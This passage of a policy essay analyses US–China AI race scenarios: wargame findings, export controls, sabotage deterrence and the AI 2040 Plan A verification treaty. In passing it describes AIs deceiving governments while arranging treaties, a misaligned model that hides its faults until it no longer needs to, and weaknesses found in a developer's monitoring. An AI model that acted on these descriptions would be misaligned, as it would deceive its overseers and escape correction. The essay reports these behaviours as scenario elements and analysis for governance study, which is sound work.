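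A different game, Intelligence Rising, is documented more fully. Players act as governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to build radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play and got a fixed structure the following year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An outside interviewing expert questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and their answers produced twelve recurring patterns. Several of these can be compared with *AI 2027*.

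| Pattern in the games | OpenBrain and DeepCent |
|---|---|
| Cyberwarfare is widespread, and theft of weights or secrets is among the most common events | China steals one model and many secrets |
| Teams often reach transformative AI at the same time | The projects are two months apart in October 2027, and level in December if OpenBrain slows down |
| Companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally | OpenBrain reassures the government and spends 3% of its compute on alignment |
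| Companies side with their own country's government | Both countries merge their leading projects, though the United States does so only in the slowdown ending |
| The losing side often uses military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI | Both governments consider attacks, but neither ending leads to a war between them |
| Players sometimes use force over Taiwan, but it doesn't decide the game | China considers an invasion |
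| Cooperation usually needs intervention from the top, and deception is common | AIs arrange the treaties and deceive one or both governments |

*AI 2027* and the games differ most on war. In both of *AI 2027*'s endings, the weaker country threatens or prepares for war but then accepts a treaty, whereas in the games the side about to lose often attacks. After four years of running the games, the facilitators had become much more worried that fears about AI could lead to a direct military conflict. *AI 2027*'s summary says that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, but neither of its endings explores war.

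The games also provide some evidence linking racing to neglected safety. This happens among companies as well as countries, and players who neglect safety often hide it from their own government. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, good outcomes almost always require coordination between players who have strong reasons to compete. Even when players agree to slow down and focus on safety, they have trouble trusting one another.

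These patterns come from three people's memories of the 43 games and are described with words such as "often" and "typically" rather than counts, so they are not probabilities. Exact counts would help only a little. If an outcome had occurred in half the games, the usual margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, and the result would still describe how people play this game rather than how governments behave.

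The game's design also influences the result. Intelligence Rising puts players into conditions that resemble a race, and one of its purposes is to make them aware of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that races develop and turn dangerous. A game of this kind can't show whether China wants to race, because the players start with roles that assume competition. An average session lasts under five hours, which leaves little time to build trust or check whether the other side is keeping an agreement.

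Players may also portray leaders inaccurately. The facilitators found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Players without experience of Chinese government are unlikely to portray China's leaders any better. The facilitators report that China was generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk in the games than the United States, where elections disrupted long-term policy. This difference may reflect players' assumptions about China more than how China would actually behave.

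Role-play is better than a written scenario at revealing moves a lone author might overlook. A writer can decide that the losing country accepts a treaty, but a player in that position may refuse and order an attack. One such game is enough to show that a plan depends on the other side's restraint.

However, playing more games could not settle the OpenBrain committee's disagreement about whether Agent-4 is misaligned, because in a game the answer has to be set by the rules or by one of the participants.

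## Would a larger American lead buy time for safety?

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, most of the Oversight Committee thinks the United States' two-month lead is too short to stop and investigate Agent-4. One proposed remedy is a much longer lead, since a developer two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead. Limits on China's access to American chips and models would widen the gap, and China might accept better terms in negotiations once it no longer expected to win. A longer lead would make it easier to be cautious, but it is less clear that anyone would use it that way, or that China would let the lead grow without responding.

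### Cashing in a lead

Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, that a larger lead would buy time for safety. He thinks the leader may have to delay for about six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from capabilities to alignment research. A lead of about two years would let it use some of that time for this work. A two-month lead, he writes, would leave no margin for safety.

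He has little hope for an early treaty, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He thinks the United States should wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His precedent is the American offer to help other countries with peaceful uses of nuclear power if they joined a nonproliferation regime.

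In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. He said a country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back. Going faster leaves less time to be careful, while export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He called this his best guess and admitted that "it may be futile".

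But while chips are scarce, export controls also speed up the leader. The Institute for Progress points out that every chip that goes to China is one that American organisations can't use. An American developer could use that chip for safety research or to build a more capable model sooner.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* presents the argument as a choice for American policymakers in 2026. Tightening the limits on China leads to the first scenario, while doing nothing or loosening them leads to the second.

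| In 2028 | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12–24 months, and growing | A few months |
| China's chips | Mostly its own, which are years behind | Its own, plus American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents abroad |
| American models | The US has disrupted distillation | Chinese developers distil them and use them for research |
| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and datacentres spread, especially in poorer countries |
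| Hacking | American defenders have the better AI | Chinese hackers get into critical systems in most countries |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the first scenario, American models gain capabilities in 2028 that Chinese models don't reach until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. It also expects the lead to attract allies and talented researchers, which would extend it, and to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, but China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces.

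Anthropic also claims that a close race would discourage responsible conduct, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper supports this mainly with evidence about China. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

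These numbers are a good reason to keep dangerous capabilities out of poorly protected models, but they are weak evidence that a close race causes carelessness, because the American developers were in the same race and did far better.

The paper asks for three kinds of policy:

- Stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to datacentres abroad, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
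- Punish distillation, make clear in law that it is illegal, and help American companies share information about it.
- Promote exports of American AI.

Each of these policies would help Anthropic's business without requiring American developers to do anything more for safety. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and less access to its models' answers, and the US government would help American companies win customers abroad.

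Anthropic has also given up some business for the same cause. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, said that since September 2025 it had refused to serve any company with majority owners from restricted regions such as China, wherever that company operated. He said no other frontier developer had gone so far. But the ban also makes distillation harder, and Anthropic would profit from a longer lead whether or not anyone used the extra time for safety, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

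### What a lead of 12 to 24 months would take

The Institute for Progress puts the present American lead at about 8 months. If it is still 8 months at the end of 2026, it would grow to 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's range, by the end of 2028 if Chinese developers slowed modestly and made 20 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months, or 83% of the American pace. It would reach 24 months, the upper end, only if their progress nearly collapsed, to 8 months' worth, or a third of the American pace.

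The Institute for Progress thinks the best policies could extend the American lead to more than two years. It cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about 7 months, and expects much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to add "several months". Countering distillation would extend the current 8-month lead to about 15 months, so the controls would have to add more than 9. The two effects also overlap. According to the institute, a small model gains less from distilling a large one, so if China had fewer chips and trained smaller models, it would already be gaining less from distillation. On these figures, a two-year lead looks optimistic, but a one-year lead looks possible.

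A lead that depends on restricting access is also vulnerable to theft. The institute says that American companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights, and it wants the government to build a highly secure datacentre as a model for protecting them. If the chance that some state steals some American company's frontier weights is about 7% a quarter, the chance of at least one such theft in two years is about 44%. The chance of China stealing the leading company's best model would be lower, but one such theft could erase most of the lead.

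A longer lead also gives China more reason to steal. For a country 24 months behind, even a theft that took three months would be well worth the effort. Better security therefore becomes more valuable as the lead grows.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably make competitive chips in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030. If he is right about the dates, export controls only have to work for a few years, even if China eventually catches up. But most of the American lead could be gone before the United States needs it if superintelligence arrives in the late 2030s.

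### Would anyone spend it?

The American lead in Anthropic's first scenario is "growing". A country that uses its lead to delay development would normally see it shrink, so the Americans in this scenario are either not delaying or gaining time faster than they use it. Anthropic writes about having time to make rules but never says that developers would slow down. The paper also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. That is probably realistic, but it means a government can always find a reason to save its lead for later.

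In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs about three months to replace Agent-4 with an equally capable aligned model, but its lead is only two months. With the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's first scenario, it could do that work and still be at least nine months ahead. But leaders might not use a longer lead this way. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead grows to three months and China offers a joint pause, yet the President refuses because the United States is winning. Anthropic would have to explain why leaders with a lead at least four times as long would choose differently.

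The 2013 race model makes it look easier than it is to turn a lead into time for safety, because it assumes a leader who cares only about winning safely and so puts every month it doesn't need for winning into safety. A government may also want those months to build military power. Situational Awareness itself compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. If a lead is worth that much, using six months of it for safety would mean giving up a significant military advantage.

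American companies could also use up the lead by competing with one another. The United States might be 18 months ahead of China while its best developer is only three months ahead of the next American one. If that developer paused alone for six months, an American rival would pass it. Anthropic's policy on pausing has the same weakness, because it depends on the company's lead over any competitor, American or Chinese.

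Amodei replies that one law can bind all the American companies, so each would know the others were taking the same precautions. He thinks the objection that China would jump ahead is "absolutely correct" when the countries are level, but that an American lead would remove it. This is probably the best argument for a lead, because it explains how companies could use the extra time for safety without any of them falling behind its American rivals. But it depends on Congress and the President wanting such a law. Rendall and colleagues object that *Situational Awareness* simply assumes Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

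The present lead of six to eight months already provides a small test. A quarter of it, the share used in Amodei's example, would be roughly six to nine weeks, while OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 took at most 25 days together. Those pauses followed serious incidents, and OpenAI did not present them as using up a lead over China. Amodei also called for a slower pace in September 2026, when the lead was still well under a year, so at least one leader was willing to slow down without first having a longer lead.

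A lead also gives defenders time to prepare, even if no one stops training. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese organisations to have widely deployable models of similar ability by the end of the year. That would give defenders about eight months to find and fix weaknesses before those models arrive, and a longer lead would give them more. This is the clearest evidence that a lead can improve safety in practice. The extra time helps against hackers and other people who misuse AI, but it would do little about a misaligned model inside the leading company.

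### How China might respond

In 2017 Amodei himself warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo quotes this warning in The Cairo Review, argues that the risks are now more pressing, and blames the controls for blocking cooperation on safety. American blacklists also make it harder for leading Chinese AI organisations to take part in international conferences, where researchers could compare methods.

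Cooperation on safety would protect people whichever country wins, so losing it matters. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the United States can share safety methods without selling chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Sharing works for published research, but Chinese companies may be less willing to adopt methods from a company that lobbies against them.

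The controls could also push Beijing into the national effort that *AI 2027* describes, though the available figures suggest that China would still end up weaker. The Institute for Progress thinks that tighter controls could raise the American advantage in compute from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, which would cut China's relative compute by at least nine-tenths. Pooling China's compute might multiply the share that goes to frontier work by two to six, so its frontier effort would have at most about 60% of the relative compute it has now. But Beijing could pool the chips it already owns within months, while a hundredfold American advantage would probably take years to build, so the policy could make the race closer for a time.

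Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, which they doubt would be easy. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Some reasons to expect restraint are that both countries have nuclear weapons and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would be greatest if one country could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan is the most likely place for a crisis because so many advanced chips come from there. Controls that keep those chips from China would also leave China with less to lose if a war stopped their production.

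Aschenbrenner acknowledges much of this. He expects strong incentives to strike first and notes that some forecasts put both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan at around 2027. His deal is meant to give China a better option than a last-ditch attack. But he would offer it once an American victory was clear, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack. China would also have to trust an American promise of non-interference that the United States might soon be able to break with few consequences.

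Two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum go further. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world that *Situational Awareness* claims only to describe. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks Americans to imagine that China is ahead, with public models about six months better than America's and so much growing secrecy around the rest that the full lead is uncertain. It concludes that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence were certain to be safe and in good hands. Imagining the roles reversed is a fair way to test the expectation that China would calmly accept a growing American lead, but it doesn't show that Beijing would choose war over a deal.

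A lead may also do less for negotiations than its supporters hope. Anthropic says productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. Yet Amodei believed in 2025 that American delegations had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety, although the United States was already ahead. He thought convincing evidence of danger would change more minds. A lead can also make the stronger country less interested in a deal, as in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

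### Extending the lead while preparing to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded with a report that tries to connect a longer American lead to a plan for using it.

Under the institute's plan, the government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that research. Those resources could go into making models safer, strengthening society's defences, or putting existing AI to wider use. The institute says progress could still be much faster than it is today. A developer that slows down alone is penalised for its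 caution, and the institute wants rules that prevent this.

This answers the main objection to Anthropic's first scenario better than Anthropic does, but the plan is least developed on the most important step, turning a longer lead into safety work. The report says that companies "could" move compute to safety once the lead was longer. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* contains a shorter version by Fist, Khan and colleagues, in which crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of such a shift. The thresholds don't exist yet. CAISI would draft them, along with guidelines for dividing resources between capabilities and safety. Fist and colleagues also say that the government lacks the institutions to coordinate a slower pace, and they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

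Congress has moved faster on widening the lead. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign datacentres, according to Anthropic, though the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would extend controls on an important type of chipmaking machine to all of China. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If these measures become law but the thresholds do not, the United States will have a longer lead without an agreed way to use it.

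## Could deterrence or an agreement slow both sides?

A longer American lead would leave the decision to slow down to the United States. Two other approaches would slow both countries. Under deterrence, each country threatens to wreck any attempt by the other to build superintelligence first. Under an agreement, both accept limits and each checks that the other complies. The most detailed proposal for an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also needs deterrence.

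### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known version of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They named it after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival using AI to bid for dominance would disable the rival's project. Since every state would expect this, none would make the bid. The three want governments to announce in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of the work inside them.

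*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the sabotage could start with cyberattacks and model poisoning and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying datacentres or chip factories. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. The United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's, the United States did the same to North Korea's, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's. But none of the targets could disable the attacker's programme in return, so these cases are better evidence that states use sabotage than that mutual deterrence works.

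Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty and little trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the idea but grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

### What AI 2027 expects sabotage to achieve

Dean's *Security Forecast* estimates how much each country's attacks slow the other's AI research. The last row of the table compares the two projects' hacking skill, measured by the longest hacking tasks each project's AI can complete half the time.

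| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American attacks slow DeepCent by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon divided by DeepCent's | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 50 |

The percentages refer to the research multiplier. In December 2027, DeepCent's multiplier is 200 after a 40% reduction, so it would have been about 333 without the American attacks. OpenBrain's is 1,000 and would have been about 1,050 without sabotage. Sabotage therefore increases OpenBrain's advantage in research speed from about 3.2 times to 5 times.

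One of Dean's footnotes doesn't match this table. It says that in August 2027, Chinese attacks held OpenBrain's multiplier to 25, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a 10% reduction, but the table lists 3%, which would put the multiplier without attacks at 25.8. The table lists 10% for American attacks on DeepCent that month, so the footnote probably mixes up the two countries.

Dean's poll of ten security professionals also asked how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. The result was about 23 times better. If that is an ordinary average, a single high answer could have raised it well above the others, since nine answers of 10 and one of 142 would average about 23. Dean treats the poll as support for a range of 10 to 50 times, and OpenBrain reaches the top of that range in December.

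If OpenBrain's advantage grows at a steady rate from August, it is about 14-fold when the Oversight Committee meets in October and passes 23-fold a few weeks later. Based on the poll's figure, the committee could not have counted on sabotage to make up for even one month of a pause.

Under these estimates, sabotage doesn't create mutual deterrence. China can barely slow OpenBrain, so its cyberattacks give Washington little reason to hold back. The United States can slow DeepCent but not stop it, since a project with a multiplier of 200 is still extremely fast. In *AI 2027*, sabotage mainly helps the leader stay ahead, and the United States uses it that way in the slowdown ending. It may not work for long. Dean tentatively expects defence to become stronger than offence on both sides during 2028.

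### Detection, thresholds and escalation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that deterrence is stable only if each country can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. In Dean's forecast, both countries lose sight of each other's work in 2027. DeepCent removes its last American spy in May, and OpenBrain removes its last Chinese one in August, just before research becomes fastest. Satellites can still find a large datacentre, but they can't show whether it is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

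Secrecy on the attacker's side also undermines deterrence, since a threat works only on a rival that knows about it. Dean expects both countries to prefer hidden attacks at first, because an unnoticed bug can hamper a project for weeks or months.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. OpenBrain's multiplier climbs throughout 2027, with no obvious point at which ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. A low threshold could soon include normal commercial work, since Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. But there would be almost no time to act if the threshold were high. If the multiplier grows at a steady rate from 25 in August to 1,000 in December, it doubles about every three weeks, so the project would become more than twice as fast while a government spent a month checking its evidence.

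Finally, sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat missile strikes as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, states would have only the threat of missiles left, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Both projects in *AI 2027* reach security level 5 for their weights by the end of 2027, and the measures that protect a model from theft would also prevent the mildest forms of sabotage.

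### The American choice in 2029

AI Futures Project prefers an agreement. In *Plan A*, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028 because by then everyone can see how important it is. The new president chooses a strategy in 2029. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the five that the scenario considers:

| Plan | Strategy |
|---|---|
| A | Make a deal with China to slow down together |
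| B | Sabotage rival projects to buy time |
| C | Spend the American lead on safety |
| D | Race to superintelligence |
| S | Shut all of it down |

The scenario follows Plan A. Plan B is close to the sabotage that *AI 2027* describes, and Plan C is what Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope a longer lead would allow.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, explains its unusual rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as they realistically would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. In the scenario, China agrees to an enforced tie because it shares many American worries and is losing the race.

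*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins with each country declaring its compute and the whole world stopping the training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require developers to publish their methods. From the early 2030s, the United States and China set a limit on how capable models may be and raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts. They then use models at that level to work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

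This "slowdown" would still be very fast by ordinary standards. According to an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Four principles

Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles. The first is to buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. AI would still improve every year, but more slowly than in the final months of *AI 2027*. He thinks people will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. A misaligned AI might also hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on noticing and fixing each problem.

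The second is complete openness about research. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research datacentres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Safety researchers could learn from one another, rivals could spot dangerous practices, and the public could find out what values companies were putting into their AI.

The third is to spread capability widely, so that no company or government has AI far beyond what everyone else can use. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two, because other companies and countries would catch up if there were no intelligence explosion or secret methods. This is one of the deal's main attractions for China, but many Americans see it as the main reason to reject the deal.

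The fourth is to keep progress reversible. The world would keep building chips during the deal, so a race after it ended would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants both countries to be able to destroy the datacentres built since the deal began if it collapses.

### Tracking the chips

Plan A has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. It starts with control over new chips, which Alexander considers easy because only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them. The two governments would order those factories to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors would check that they complied. Most existing chips are in datacentres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. They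 would move these to "whitesites", licensed datacentres that the other country's auditors may inspect.

The auditors then have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or just running an approved one, ideally without learning the owner's secrets. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a method in which devices on the datacentre's network record the data that passes through, and the owner commits to that record so that nobody can change it later. In a room with no outside connection, evaluators check a random sample, for example by repeating the calculation.

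The sample of records can be small. If 1% of the records are false, a random check of 500 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the same check will almost certainly find none, but so little falsification could not hide a large training run.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that checks on datacentres appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first installation would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that checks would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacentre.

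Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He adds that the verification system requires more trust than its supporters claim, because each country still has to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, who might also be spies.

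### Why a secret project would probably fail

A country could use undetected chips to run a secret project. AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. To win, the project would have to stay hidden throughout and progress fast enough. In a passage that a commenter quotes on its blog, AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that a secret project would not be worth attempting. For example, two independent chances of 30% would give a 9% chance of both.

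If the United States and China each hid the same percentage of their chips, the United States would have about ten times as much secret compute. In the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has about 8%. If each hid 1.5% of its own, the United States would have 1.2% of the world's compute for its secret project and China would have 0.12%. On these figures, American cheating is the greater danger, although most of the debate in English is about Chinese cheating.

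The estimate assumes that a secret project can't find a design that needs far less compute. One reply defending the plan, in a LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that sudden improvements that need much less than frontier compute have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A makes them more likely. That is reasonable for the first few years, but the deal puts huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on research, and a secret project can read everything the open projects publish. Alexander accepts that chips and algorithms may improve until an ordinary university's hardware can train a dangerous AI, at which point no agreement of this kind could work. He gives this as one reason to finish within a few decades.

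### Deterrence inside the agreement

Plan A uses "mutually assured compute destruction" to make progress reversible. Almost all American datacentres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China's datacentres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it could cut off the messages and destroy the other's datacentres.

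Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* shows how much depends on this threat. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would be 5² = 25 times as fast and take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast and take less than a day.

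The other country would then have to detect the cheating, decide what to do and destroy the datacentres within days or hours. Forethought most doubts that it would choose to destroy them. If the United States cheated and China responded, both would lose their datacentres, along with the chip factories and robots that by then made up most of their economies. China would also end up relatively weaker. Under the deal, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both fell back on the older chips they had in storage. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation for striking first, but here the same fear would discourage China from punishing a cheat.

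Friedman worries instead that datacentres a rival can easily destroy might tempt it to attack first, or to attack after a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than countries with interests of their own. Zvi thinks Canada would not be especially hard to persuade if the money were good enough.

Forethought proposes that countries instead stop building chip factories and datacentres, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement then broke down, AI progress would speed up less sharply. But the models would probably be harder to supervise, because large models that reason in readable text need plenty of compute. Forethought leans towards starting this way, since countries could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. It remains sympathetic to Plan A overall. Its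 criticism is more damaging than most because it accepts the plan's aims and relies largely on the plan's own estimates.

### Would Washington give up its lead?

Plan A offers China access to American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspections can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both countries. Forethought adds that China would be in a much stronger position to win if the deal later failed.

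A calculation shows how the two governments could see the same deal differently. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, an equal share under the deal is worth 0.5, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, so the deal is worth 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. If the United States would win 80% of races that didn't end in disaster, racing is worth more to it than the deal unless racing carries more than a 47% risk of disaster. China, which would win the other 20%, does better with the deal at any level of risk.

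So a president who thought racing carried a 15% risk of disaster would turn the deal down. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions, so he would accept the deal. The risk needed to justify the deal is lower if a disaster is much worse than losing to China, as human extinction would be.

He replies that a lead in AI is less valuable to its owner than a lead in nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that has them, and a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence could turn on its makers or help one person take over the government, which would give many Americans their own reasons to want the deal. He also sees the nuclear nonproliferation treaty as an example of a leading power restraining itself to get an agreement. Zvi responds that critics who say America or China would never agree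 should get to work on an alternative. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't make either government more likely to sign.

Kokotajlo has also moved towards a plan that requires less of Washington at the start. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Since much Chinese progress builds on American progress, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese developers need American models, which is disputed.

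Friedman doubts that either government could carry out the full plan even if its leaders wanted to. An American president would need Congress to pass laws and fund them, the Senate to approve a formal treaty, and the courts to accept the plan's effects on private property. China's government can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and to admitting what its military does. Its leaders might understand the danger and still settle for weaker AI to keep control of it and avoid foreign inspections.

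### Does a cheat win just by slowing the other side?

The commenter on AI Futures Project's blog has a different objection, that China could sign the deal, run a secret project and come out ahead whatever happened to the project, because the deal would slow the United States. A 10% chance of success would then add to China's gain rather than deter it from cheating.

But China would also get that benefit by keeping the deal. Compared with complying, a secret project would give it a small chance of victory and a larger chance of getting caught. If it were caught and the United States carried out its threat, China would lose its new datacentres and return to having a tenth of American compute. The objection is therefore more relevant to why Beijing would sign than to whether it would cheat. It becomes more serious if China doubts that the United States would carry out the threat, which is Forethought's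 main worry.

The authors are not confident that the deal would happen or last. Rodriguez and Cox report that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, while Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. He also reports that, in their analysis, the agreement has a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 2–10% that such a deal is made and still works well after a decade.

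The agreement also has no procedures for making decisions, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post. Someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling and which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. If the two governments disagreed about either, the inspectors could only report that both were keeping to the old rules.

### A stricter treaty, and inspectors in the laboratories

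Some researchers think Plan A goes too fast. Nate Soares of MIRI calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment would reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He hopes the attempt would frighten leaders into choosing Plan S. Plan A expresses some sympathy for a shutdown, but argues that it would be unstable and hard to sell.

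In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty closer to Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model and tracks chips to enforce the limit. People could keep using today's AI. The treaty would also restrict research that could make AI more dangerous, whereas Plan A would publish nearly all research.

The treaty restricts research because new methods could undermine its limit on training. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, then after five years a developer could get as much from a permitted training run as from one about 180 times larger today. The treaty could lower its limit every year, but it would eventually have to cover hardware that universities own. Restricting research would slow this process, but the restrictions would be much harder to check than the limit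 on training, because researchers can exchange ideas without using any chips.

A third proposal, made in Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Resident evaluators could find the kind of weakness that METR and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring, and could see what a company does with its best models before it sells them. They would be little help in finding a secret datacentre elsewhere. Their reports could also reassure China only if Beijing trusted the evaluators, which is why Plan A lets each country send its own auditors.

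### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Support for slowing down grew within the industry during 2026. In a July letter, employees asked Washington to back tools for pacing AI research. Amodei's essay later called for evaluators, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

The two governments have agreed to much less. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and work on preventing crises between their armed forces. AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes a Chinese analyst who saw the working-level contacts as a sign that both governments wanted something more durable than a friendship between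 leaders.

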